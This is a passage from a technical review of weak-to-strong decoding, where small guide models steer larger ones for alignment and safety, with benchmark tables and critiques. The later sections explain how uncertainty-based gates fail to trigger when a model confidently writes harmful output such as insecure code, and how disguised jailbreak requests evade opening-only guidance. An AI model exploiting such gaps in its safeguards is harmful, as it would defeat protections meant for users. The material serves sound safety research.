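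The guide supplied about 10% of the tokens in most tests. When both models cached their computation for the prefix, Nudging ran at 87% of the strong model's normal speed.

### Drafting the opening

Song and colleagues switch models only once per response. A small aligned model drafts the start, and the large base model writes the rest. They call their method Weak-to-Strong Decoding, which is also the name of the whole family.

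The researchers let a weak model write the opening because, they argue, a base model rarely begins a good answer unaided but can continue one. They took more than 700 prompts with well-aligned answers and compared the first 100 tokens of each answer with nine openings from the base model. The base model assigned the aligned openings only moderate probability, although they led to better responses. It predicted the following text more easily as it was given more of an aligned answer, with most of the improvement near the start.

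As in speculative decoding, the strong model computes the probability of every drafted token in one pass. The program keeps the draft up to the first point where the geometric mean of six consecutive probabilities reaches 0.8, and the strong model writes the rest. Averaging prevents one predictable word from triggering the switch. If five of the probabilities are 0.9 and the sixth is 0.5, the mean is 0.82 and the strong model takes over. If the sixth is 0.3, the mean is 0.75 and the draft continues. The draft can be at most 512 tokens long.

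The guide, Pilot-3B, is a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that Song and colleagues tuned with DPO on 31,398 prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent:

| Strong model | AlpacaEval 2, alone | AlpacaEval 2, with draft | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5 | 20.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5 | 23.7 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
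| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 23.3 | 82.6 | 85.5 |

The best competing method, which puts example answers to other questions in the prompt, scored between 7.8% and 9.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Scores on a programming test rose by one to three points, and each token took about as long as with the strong model alone. Full alignment still works better, as Zhou and colleagues measured 34.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

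It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from Pilot-3B's text. The main comparison leaves out Pilot-3B's scores when it answers alone, and AlpacaEval 2 scores rose sharply when stricter settings made Pilot-3B write more of each response. In 57 of 100 sampled responses, Pilot-3B had already begun the detailed answer before the larger model took over. Pilot-3B also learned partly from the responses of a 70-billion-weight aligned model, so its guidance comes partly from a model as large as those it steers.

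On arithmetic, the drafting model hands over early. Its opening can set the form of an answer but doesn't give the model that takes over the skill to finish it, so that second model's ability determines the result. Pilot-3B alone solves 77.3% of GSM8K, but when it drafts for the weaker Gemma-2-2B, the pair solves only 39.1%, compared with 33.6% for Gemma-2-2B alone.

### Mixing the first six tokens

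If the opening of a response matters most, a few guided tokens may be enough to produce a refusal. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) test this with AlignBeam, a method for models that have lost their safety training or never had it. They use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to guide five strong models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The five include models specialized for medicine, finance and mathematics.

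For each of the first six tokens, the program takes the guide's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text and encodes the text in the strong model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, its new weight is

α × π_W(token) + (1 − α) × π_S(token)

with α = 0.5, before rescaling. By default the program drops tokens that split into several, about 12% of them when the models come from different families. The three highest-scoring first tokens start three separate responses. After the sixth token, the strong model completes each response alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

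The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, three mixed tokens worked nearly as well as six, with refusal rates of 92.7% and 93.5% on AdvBench. Accuracy on arithmetic and medical questions fell by 0.4 points in a setting that used less compute, with one response and no judge.

The comparison with a much simpler method is less favorable. Chawla and colleagues also started every response from Llama-3.1-8B with a fixed sentence saying that the model cannot comply. The table gives the percentage of requests refused:

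| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | Harmless, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Fixed opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

Using the fixed opening makes the model refuse slightly more harmful requests and slightly more harmless ones, and it requires no second model. AlignBeam takes about five times as long as ordinary generation, or twice as long with one response.

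Refusals on XSTest also rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, and Chawla and colleagues count these as unnecessary. But XSTest includes some requests that a model should refuse, so the two harmless sets in the table measure unnecessary refusals more clearly.

Guiding only the opening also leaves the rest of the response unprotected. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests within longer stories, the refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. DeepSeek-Math-7B sometimes began with a refusal and then answered the harmful request, so it needed 20 mixed tokens.

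### A speculative decoder that steers

Speculative decoding already lets a small model write most of the tokens, but its acceptance rule removes any effect on the output distribution. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, change the rule so that the effect of tuning remains. The tuned small model π_W drafts tokens, and the program keeps each one with probability

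min(1, π_S / π_W0)

where the standard rule would divide by π_W, the model that drafted the token. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement in proportion to π_W × (π_S/π_W0 − 1), using only tokens for which this number is positive. The acceptance rule now corrects for the difference between the strong model and the untuned small one, and leaves the shift from π_W0 to π_W in place. The intended result is π_S × π_W/π_W0, the same product that emulated fine-tuning uses.

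Li and colleagues present a proof that this recovers the exact optimum for reward with a KL penalty. The proof assumes that the small model was tuned perfectly and treats the products as summing to 1. In the earlier two-token example, the products were 0.24 and 0.64, which sum to 0.88, so emulated fine-tuning rescaled the second to 0.73. The new rule drafts the second token 80% of the time and keeps 80% of those drafts (0.4/0.5), which gives it a probability of 0.64, so the steering is weaker than intended. The two methods agree only when the products sum to 1.

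The table gives average scores from a separate reward model on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The guides had 500, 125 and 350 million weights respectively:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.63 | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Standard speculative decoding | 5.74 | 2.00 | 3.85 |
| Best-of-N (N = 10, 5, 5) | 6.37 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 6.14 | 3.88 | 4.06 |

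The new method was 2.9 to 5.1 times as fast as best-of-N on the OPT models and 5.4 times as fast on Llama-3-8B, though slower than ordinary sampling on all three. Its rewards are hard to interpret because standard speculative decoding, which should produce the same distribution as ordinary sampling, scored 1.21 lower than ordinary sampling on OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher on OPT-13B. These differences must come from sampling noise or the implementation, and they are about as large as the new method's gains. Tuning also lowered the average reward of the two OPT guides when they answered alone, so the assumption of perfect tuning looks doubtful.

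### Taking turns at reasoning

Guides that supply an opening or a refusal contribute little to hard problems. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model as a guide that contributes to the reasoning itself. During training, the guide and a frozen copy of the original small model take turns extending one chain of reasoning, and the frozen copy writes the final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and updates only the guide, using only the passages it wrote. After training, a stronger frozen model replaces the copy.

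This procedure trains the guide to write passages that have a high value when the weak copy continues them, so a passage that helps the copy could still distract the strong model. In the first experiments, Qwen3-1.7B guided Qwen3-4B on 128 questions in each subject:

| Guide | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Trained alone by reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 79.6% |
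| Trained with a partner (Allspark) | 96.1% | 82.8% |

Ordinary guides made the strong model worse, even after reinforcement learning had made the guides better at mathematics. Allspark training removed most of this harm, but the guided model still did not clearly outperform the strong model alone. Their scores differed by only one question in mathematics and two in logic.

Published transcripts show how a weak guide can help or hurt. In a problem about an octagon inside a square, the guide suggested cutting off the corners, and the strong model then computed the correct area. In a programming task, the guide wrote a faulty list of number words. The strong model repeated the mistake, and its program spelled 99 as "eighty-nine", although it had solved the task without the guide.

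The larger tests use puzzles from the public training set of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from a few example grids. The guide was Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights and uses 12 billion for each token. On 96 puzzles with three attempts each, it raised the best accuracy of Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, from 78.1% to 81.6%. In an earlier test with one attempt per puzzle, Inkling scored 75.0% alone, 66.7% with an untrained guide and 76.0% with a trained one. Training again helped mainly by stopping the guide from lowering Inkling's accuracy.

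The gains were larger in other families. The same guide added 11.5 points to Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion weights. It added 17.7 points to Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion weights) with moderate reasoning and 5.2 points with full reasoning. However, when the guided pair reached its reasoning limit, the program ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, while a model working alone had to stop reasoning and begin its answer unprompted. Some of the unguided models' failures may therefore be cases where the model never wrote an answer. Liang and colleagues did not run an untrained guide with these two models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this difference.

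Liang and colleagues estimate that the guidance also raised the cost of an attempt by Kimi from 14.7 to 17.7 cents. The cost rose even though the final transcripts were 7.7% shorter, because each model has to process what the other has written.

### Guides that make the text worse

Nudging assumes that the guide chooses better tokens wherever the strong model is uncertain. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested this assumption with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. The results varied greatly with the pairing. Llama and Gemma guides sometimes succeeded, both within and across families, while pairs in which Qwen guided Qwen did worse than the base model on every benchmark.

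A base model could benefit much more from one guide than from another. On a sample of 100 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% alone, 59% with a 1-billion-weight Gemma guide and 27% with a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen guide. Gan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' vocabularies, but how often the guide's word was among the base model's likely tokens did not predict the score.

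The share of tokens at which the guide intervened was more informative. Pairs with higher intervention rates tended to score lower, and the correlation was statistically significant on three benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and XSTest. Gan and colleagues estimate that guidance becomes excessive at roughly 20% of tokens, though the threshold varies by benchmark. They suggest that errors compound. If the guide writes a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, the next steps make less sense, the base model becomes uncertain again, and the guide intervenes more often.

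The correlation alone can't establish that interventions lower the score. Each benchmark contributed only nine pairs, and the other three benchmarks showed no significant relationship. A base model that is poor at a task would also be uncertain more often and score lower with any guide. Comparing two guides for the same base model avoids the last problem. On arithmetic, the Gemma guide intervened at about 15% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens and the Qwen guide at about 22%, so the guide affects both the rate and the score. But the interventions themselves may not be the cause, because a guide that writes unhelpful text could cause both the wrong answers and the extra uncertainty.

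Gan and colleagues tested the rate directly by rejecting all further guidance once interventions passed 15% of the tokens. Accuracy on arithmetic fell for all four pairs. Gemma-2-9B went from 54% to 46% with a Qwen guide and from 67% to 58% with a Llama guide. The cap discards useful words along with harmful ones, and the base model still has to continue from a point where it is uncertain. Accuracy fell even with the Llama guide, whose average intervention rate was only 10%, possibly because interventions cluster at the start of an answer, where a few are enough to exceed 15% of the text so far.

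These results suggest that a high rate is a symptom of poor guidance. It is still a useful warning, because developers can measure it on a small set of prompts without knowing the correct answers.

### Blending by confidence

Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, keeps Nudging's threshold but combines the two models' predictions. Let p_S and p_W be the highest probabilities that the strong model and the guide give to any token, and let t be the guide's preferred token. When p_S is below 0.4, the program computes

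α = p_W / (p_S + p_W) + 0.1 × π_S(t)

with α limited to at most 1, and picks the token with the highest value of

α × π_W(token) + (1 − α) × π_S(token)

For example, suppose the strong model gives token A a probability of 0.35 and token B 0.10, while the guide gives A 0.30 and B 0.40. Nudging would write B. In BlendIn, α is 0.54, the blended probabilities are 0.32 for A and 0.26 for B, and the program writes A. If the guide instead gave B 0.90 and A 0.05, α would be 0.73 and B's blended probability would be much higher than A's. The formula measures the guide's confidence, not its reliability, so a guide that is confidently wrong gets more weight than one that is unsure.

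The paper's headline is an improvement of up to 50%, which comes from tests on 100 questions per benchmark. Its tests on the full benchmarks show almost no change. The table gives scores in percent, with Nudging first and BlendIn second:

| Guide and strong model | Benchmark | 100 questions | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama | GSM8K | 27 → 31 | 29 → 29 |
| Qwen, Gemma | GSM8K | 54 → 56 | 50 → 50 |
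| Qwen, Llama | TruthfulQA | 48 → 50 | 46 → 47 |
| Qwen, Llama | XSTest | 3 → 4 | 52 → 54 |
| Llama, Gemma | XSTest | 10 → 15 | 90 → 90 |

The 50% improvement is the rise from 10 to 15 correct answers in the last row. On the full benchmarks, every change lies well within the 95% confidence intervals. The XSTest scores in the two columns differ by more than random sampling can explain, so the scoring probably differed. BlendIn also reports two GSM8K results for the Qwen and Llama pair with the same settings, 29% in one table and 12% in another.

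BlendIn outperformed stricter acceptance rules. One filter accepted the guide's token only if it was among the strong model's likely tokens and the guide was more confident than the strong model. This filter reduced arithmetic accuracy from 58% to 45% when Llama guided Llama. The evidence that guides can fail is therefore much stronger than the evidence that blending fixes the problem.

### Writing past the correct answer

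A guide can also spoil a response after the strong model has solved the problem. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, applied BlendIn-style guidance to models tuned for mathematics, programming and medicine. A general-purpose guide may favor adding an explanation or another example where a specialized model would produce the special marker that ends a response.

The table shows what happened to Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on GSM8K. The first column counts outputs in which text continued after an end marker, and the second counts those that contained the correct answer but ended with a different one:

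| Guide | Continued past an end marker | Correct answer buried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral-8B (same family) | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

With the Qwen guide, 84.8% of the wrong outputs contained the correct answer. That figure slightly overstates the guide's effect, since more than half of Mathstral's wrong outputs without a guide also contained the correct answer, perhaps because the number appeared in an intermediate step. But the share of all outputs that were wrong yet contained the correct answer rose by 49.8 points while accuracy fell by 51.3, so these outputs account for nearly all of the loss in accuracy.

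Continuing past the end marker did little harm by itself. The Llama and Gemma guides caused this as often as Qwen did, but lowered the score by only about three points. The harm depends on what comes next, because the scoring takes the last number in the output and any further calculation can replace the correct answer. The program that joins the two models may also be partly at fault, since it could prevent the extra text by stopping at the end marker. Gan and colleagues reject the related idea of scoring the first answer in the text, because each subject would need its own rule for finding it.

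### Steering hidden states instead

Their fix, CREST, adjusts the strong model's hidden states instead of mixing token probabilities. This also addresses a second weakness of Nudging and BlendIn, which don't intervene when a specialized model writes harmful text confidently.

CREST has a setup stage for each pair of models. Using 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, the program fits a linear map from the guide's hidden states to the strong model's. It also finds the direction in the strong model's hidden states that separates the openings of its responses to safe prompts from those to unsafe ones. Each new request then goes through these steps:

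1. The strong model writes a short opening, 15 tokens in mathematics and programming and one in medicine.
2. The program compares the opening's hidden state with the safe direction. If the opening looks safe, the strong model continues without steering.
3. Otherwise, the guide processes the request with a safety instruction in front of it, and then the opening that the strong model wrote. The difference between the two hidden states gives a direction toward a safe response.
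4. The program maps this direction into the strong model and adds it to the hidden states for the next 50 tokens. The strong model then continues alone.

CREST changes hidden states, which changes the probabilities computed from them, including that of the end marker. Gan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that CREST cannot suppress the end marker because it does not modify token probabilities. But the steering affects at most 50 tokens, and only in responses that look unsafe, so the model can stop normally in most cases.

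With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide, the safety results were as follows:

| Measure | No guide | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (lower is better) | 18% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| Safe responses, mathematics model | 92% | 95% | 92% | 96% |
| Refusals of unsafe medical requests | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

CREST clearly improved only the programming model. In mathematics its lead over Nudging was one point, and the medical model was already refusing nearly everything. The medical score fell to 96% when the program cut the first few words from the response given to the judge model, mostly because the judge then missed the refusal. Steering changed scores on ordinary programming, mathematics and medical questions by no more than one point.

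CREST took 1.3 times as long as the unguided model, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 times for Nudging. Nudging's figure is far above Fei and colleagues' measurement because the version in this comparison sent separate requests to the two models, including about 31 to the guide per answer. CREST consults the guide at most twice per answer, but it requires access to both models' hidden states, so it can't steer a model available only through an API.

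## Deciding at which tokens to intervene

Value guidance in its basic form changes the probabilities of every token, while Nudging calls on the guide only where the strong model is unsure. The rule that decides whether the guide may act is a gate. For each prefix s, the gate computes g(s), which is either 1 or 0, and the policy becomes

π(a | s) ∝ π_S(a | s) × exp(λ V(s + a)) if g(s) = 1

π(a | s) = π_S(a | s) if g(s) = 0

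The intervention rate is the share of tokens with g(s) = 1. Dense guidance has a rate of 100%.

Gates are useful because real guides make mistakes and take compute to run. With exact soft values, reweighting every token would already give the best balance between reward and KL divergence, so skipping tokens couldn't improve it.

### The signals available

| Signal | The gate opens when | Must run at every token |
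|---|---|---|
| Position | the token is among the first w | strong model |
| Top probability | the strong model's most likely token has a probability below τ | strong model |
| Entropy | the strong model's distribution is spread out, with entropy above τ | strong model |
| Attention | the strong model has just looked far back in the text | strong model |
| Guide's confidence | the guide clearly prefers one action | both |
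| Predicted value | the value of the proposed token is below c | both |
| Disagreement | the two models prefer different tokens | both |

A language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the middle of a phrase, it attends mostly to nearby words. When it attends to more distant words, it may be starting a new idea, where guidance could matter more.

Top-k reweighting takes m + kn units of compute per token, and how much of this a gate saves depends largely on what it reads (last column). A gate that reads only the strong model and intervenes at 20% of tokens cuts the value model's share from kn to 0.2kn. The value model must still process the skipped text before it can score a new candidate, which adds 0.8n. A gate that reads the guide saves less, because the guide must run before the gate can decide.

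### Top probability and entropy compared

Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy, measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, is zero when one token is certain and log n when n tokens are equally likely. Nudging and BlendIn use top probability, typically with a threshold of 0.4. Hu and colleagues use entropy and get their best results with a threshold near 1.0.

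The entropy rule allows intervention wherever the top-probability rule does. If no token has a probability above 0.4, the lowest possible entropy is 1.05 nats, reached when three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This is above the threshold of 1.0. Hu and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm, but the result also holds in base 2, where the minimum is 1.52.

The reverse doesn't hold, as these examples show:

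| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Top probability below 0.4 | Entropy above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39, 0.39, 0.22 | 1.07 | opens | opens |
| 0.5, and fifty tokens with 0.01 each | 2.65 | stays shut | opens |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | stays shut | stays shut |

In the second row, half of the probability is spread over fifty unlikely tokens, which the top-probability rule ignores. Opening the gate there may achieve little, however, because Hu and colleagues sample from only the ten most likely tokens. That would discard 41 of the fifty and raise the most likely token's probability to 0.85.

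The third row is more worrying for safety. The entropy of a choice between two tokens is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. So if a model is evenly split between "Sure" and "Sorry", both gates stay shut at the token that may decide whether it refuses.

### Testing the gates against each other

Hu and colleagues compared random, positional, entropy and attention gates, all using a value model trained with the aggregate loss as the guide. They reused the setup from their test of value models, with harmful requests from HEx-PHI and ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, and varied each gate's threshold to cover a range of intervention rates. The random gate was a control because it skips tokens without using any information about them.

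The entropy gate did best at nearly every rate. The random gate did worse throughout, so the benefit doesn't come just from intervening less. The positional gate was competitive on harmful requests at low rates, but it soon stopped improving and did poorly on ordinary instructions. Attention gates were inconsistent. Plain entropy also beat gates that open when entropy or attention distance jumps relative to the previous token.

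The positions where the entropy gate opened explain part of this pattern. They clustered near the start of the answer on harmful requests, so a positional gate selected many of the same tokens there, but they were spread evenly on ordinary instructions. Harmful requests also produced higher entropy overall, so the same threshold led to more intervention on them.

In larger tests with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, the best results nearly always came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens. The table compares dense guidance with the entropy gate on 100 prompts of each kind, using average scores from a separate reward model:

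| Model and requests | No guide | Every token | Entropy gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |

On harmful requests, dense guidance scored slightly higher than gated guidance for all three models. Gated guidance scored higher only on ordinary instructions, and only for the Qwen models. This advantage is uncertain, because dense guidance of Qwen3-1.7B scored 5.53 on a different sample of 100 instructions. The results are stronger evidence that a gate can skip many tokens with little or no loss of quality than that skipping them improves the text.

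The saving in compute is clearer. Guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings. Hu and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice the compute of ordinary decoding, compared with eight times for best-of-8, but both figures are incomplete. With a value model as large as the strong model and k = 10, gated guidance takes about 3.8 times the compute of ordinary decoding, and best-of-8 takes 16 times once scoring the eight finished answers is included. Best-of-8 therefore still uses about four times as much compute as gated guidance.

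### Why guiding every token can hurt

Hu and colleagues argue that dense guidance can lower quality because the value model's scores contain noise and can conflict with what the strong model has already learned about writing fluent text.

Noise in the value model's scores can make a wrong word much more likely. Suppose the strong model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.98 and a wrong one 0.02, and the value model mistakenly scores the wrong word 3 points higher. With λ = 1, the wrong word's probability rises to 0.29. An error of 3 points isn't large when guidance moves average scores by 20 points or more. Most positions in a text have one word that clearly fits, so a dense guide has many chances to make this mistake. The same error does less harm where the strong model is uncertain, because the alternatives are usually all reasonable.

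Two further results fit this account. Increasing λ under dense guidance made the Qwen models worse on ordinary instructions, while gated guidance could benefit from a larger λ. Moderate guidance also lowered the average entropy of the guided distributions toward the level of an aligned model, but beyond some point more intervention raised it again. The researchers attribute this rise to noise overriding choices the strong model had been sure of. But low entropy wasn't enough for good text, since entropy kept falling as λ rose from 0.5 to 4 while scores leveled off or dropped.

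The noise account also implies that a weaker guide should intervene less often. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that lower intervention rates worked best when small value models guided larger models. But larger models are often more certain of their next token and need less correction, which may explain the lower rates better than errors in the guide do.

### Asking whether the guide is confident

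When the strong model is uncertain about a token, the guide may not be competent to help. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the guide's confidence to decide when to intervene. The guide comes from MARA, a method introduced in *Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025). It is a network of about 4 million weights that takes the strong model's last hidden state as input and accepts or rejects the token the strong model proposes. If the guide rejects the token, the program moves on to the next most likely one.

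In the original method, this guide evaluates every token. Zhu and colleagues found that the guide's entropy was close to log 2, the maximum for two actions, on most tokens, in every subject they tested and throughout the answers. The guide was therefore about as likely to accept most tokens as to reject them, yet a rejection at 51% counted as much as one at 99%. Training may explain some of this entropy, because the guide was trained with soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied.

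Their method, TUSA, measures confidence as C = log 2 − H, where H is the entropy of the guide's choice between accept and reject. A guide that is 60% sure has a confidence of 0.02, and one that is 90% sure has 0.37. TUSA multiplies C by the proposed word's rarity in a large collection of documents, scaled from 0 to 1. It lets the guide intervene when the product exceeds a threshold that moves with recent scores. The rarity factor is meant to keep the guide from intervening on common words such as "the" and "of".

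This has an obvious weakness with "not" and "never", which are common words that can reverse a sentence's meaning. Zhu and colleagues reply that high confidence can make up for low rarity, but this effect is limited because C can't exceed 0.69. A word with a rarity of 0.05 can therefore score at most 0.035, even if the guide is certain. A word with a rarity of 0.5 reaches the same score when the guide is only about 69% sure.

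TUSA skipped about half of the tokens. Zhu and colleagues compared it with dense MARA on five instruction-tuned models and three sets of harmful requests. Each cell shows the change in helpfulness, then in harmlessness, as the percentage of comparisons TUSA won minus the percentage it lost:

| Strong model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | +36.2 / −5.5 | +28.3 / −11.6 | +17.2 / −7.2 |
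| Mistral-7B v0.2 | +13.6 / +4.5 | +28.9 / −19.6 | +11.9 / −6.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | +6.0 / −1.5 | +7.1 / −10.1 | +9.0 / −5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.0 / +3.5 | −2.0 / +12.6 | +3.5 / +11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0 / +4.0 | +8.0 / −0.6 | +0.4 / +1.6 |

Helpfulness rose in 14 of the 15 cases, but harmlessness fell in nine, including eight of the nine with Mistral models. The paper's headline gain in "safety preference", of up to 15.6%, comes from the top left cell, where harmlessness fell by 5.5. This measure counts a win only when a response is both more helpful and more harmless, a loss only when it is worse on both, and everything else as a tie. In that cell TUSA had 61 wins and 30 losses, and more than half of the comparisons (108) were ties. Compared with using no guide, TUSA was more harmless in 11 of the 15 cases. On Mistral, then, adding the gate mostly made answers more helpful but lost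 part of MARA's gain in safety.

On two sets of mostly ordinary instructions, TUSA beat dense MARA on the combined measure for every model, by about 5 points on average. It also beat a random gate with the same intervention rate by 6 to 12 points on the three harmful sets, which supports Hu and colleagues' finding that the choice of tokens matters. But the guide's confidence contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Without the rarity term, the gate improved on dense guidance by at most 4.5 points, while the full method improved on it by up to 11.

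TUSA also saved no time. The guide evaluated 70% fewer tokens, but it still had to run once per step to compute its confidence, and the strong model took 94% of the running time anyway. With a guide this small, a gate is worth using only if it improves the text.

### How few tokens need to change

The intervention rates above depend on imperfect signals and guides. To find out how few changes could be enough, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a nearly ideal guide in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They gave the same prefix to Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. When the two models' most likely tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

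The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME competition problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from using the trained model alone, which scored 19.3%. The replacements also changed the text between them, since answers became nearly twice as long as the base model's.

Every answer produced this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing only that first word on the base model raised accuracy to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, so intervening only at the start would miss more than half of the benefit on these problems.

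Finding the right positions wasn't enough either. When the researchers kept the same opening but wrote the base model's own most likely token at each disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often uses before checking its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

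This guide was as large as the model it steered and much better at the task, and it had to run at every token. The 4% therefore shows how sparse good guidance can be, and a weak guide may not achieve it. For a practical gate, the more relevant question is whether the base model's own uncertainty could have located the important positions. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the two models' distributions differed most, and tested how well several signals from the base model ranked these above the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

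| Signal from the base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Top probability | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Position in the answer | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| Classifier using six signals | 0.969 | 0.980 |

Entropy and top probability identified the marked positions equally well. Token position was nearly useless, though it had partly worked on harmful requests. To catch 90% of the marked positions, the classifier would have to trigger an intervention at roughly 15% to 17% of all tokens, close to the lower end of the range that Hu and colleagues found best.

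A base model's uncertainty shows where training changed the distribution, but is much worse at showing whether the token the model wrote there was a mistake. On a separate set of problems, the best single signal scored only 0.63 at finding bad tokens, defined as those whose probability reinforcement learning had lowered most.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BACo, a method for restoring the variety that alignment removes. Ten answers from Llama-3-8B to the same prompt fell into about eight groups with different meanings, compared with fewer than three for its aligned version, but the aligned model's answers were much better. BACo switches between the two models token by token, using the base model when it is uncertain. Nudging does the opposite and uses the aligned model for those tokens. Both can work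 because several continuations are possible where the base model is uncertain, and which model should choose among them depends on the purpose of the system.

Wang and colleagues compared several gates by the range of good combinations of variety and quality each could reach. Top probability alone scored 0.415 and random switching scored 0.451. Random switching also did slightly better on measures of variety in meaning, although Wang and colleagues present its gains as superficial. Top probability beat random switching, with a score of 0.474, only with an added rule that assigns punctuation and formatting to the aligned model. Entropy with the same rule scored 0.446. As in TUSA, a gate based on confidence improved when it also used a simple fact about the word itself.

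### A model that is confidently harmful

Gates based on the strong model's uncertainty can miss harmful outputs, whichever guide is used. Gan and colleagues point out that a specialized model may write working malware or recommend a dangerous drug with high confidence at every step. Its uncertainty then stays too low to trigger the guide.

Suppose a model tuned to comply with every request assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "Sorry" 0.05 after a harmful request. The entropy is low (0.20 nats) and the top probability is high, so neither the entropy rule nor the top-probability rule triggers guidance. A good value model might estimate the chance of a safe answer at 0.05 after "Sure" and 0.95 after "Sorry". Guidance with λ = 4 would then raise the probability of "Sorry" to 0.66, but because neither rule triggers it, the probability stays at 0.05.

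Tuning may make this more common. Yang (2026) reports in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that alignment tuning concentrates probability sharply at the start of an answer. If tuning for compliance has a similar effect, an uncertainty gate would open least often at the tokens where a refusal usually begins. Hu and colleagues' good results on harmful requests don't rule this out, since they came from ordinary base and instruction-tuned models, which were less certain on such requests. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects on what follows.

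The closest test is Gan and colleagues' experiment with a programming model, in which Nudging and BlendIn barely changed how often the model wrote insecure code. The objection predicts this result, but the gate may not be the cause. If the guide also writes insecure code, the result would be the same even if the gate opened at the right tokens. A direct test would record how certain the programming model was at the tokens that made its code insecure.

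Several other signals could catch confident harm:

- A positional gate opens at the first few tokens however certain the model is, as AlignBeam does, but it can't catch harm that begins later.
- Disagreement between the models works anywhere in the answer. But a general-purpose guide will also disagree with a medical model about correct medical terms, so many of the interventions would be false.
- The guide's confidence is independent of the strong model's. TUSA opens readily at words such as "trafficking", but the drop in harmlessness on Mistral suggests that its gate also skipped tokens that dense guidance would have corrected.
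- A probe on the strong model's hidden states can recognize a harmful answer that the model is writing confidently. Gan and colleagues use one in CREST, and read the strong model's states because the guide may lack the knowledge to tell a harmful answer from a correct technical one. CREST reduced insecure code more than Nudging or BlendIn did, but it checks only once, near the start of the answer.
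- Predicted value addresses the problem most directly, since it estimates how the answer will turn out regardless of how likely each token is.

A value gate can score only the token the strong model has chosen, rather than every candidate, and consider alternatives if the value is too low. With a value model a tenth of the strong model's size, this check adds about 10% to the compute for each token instead of doubling it. It could also run alongside an entropy gate, which would handle the uncertain tokens. However, the value model must still recognize the harm. A small model can learn that "Sure" is a bad reply to a request for a weapon, but it may miss the flaw in a plausible line of code.

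## How thresholds are chosen

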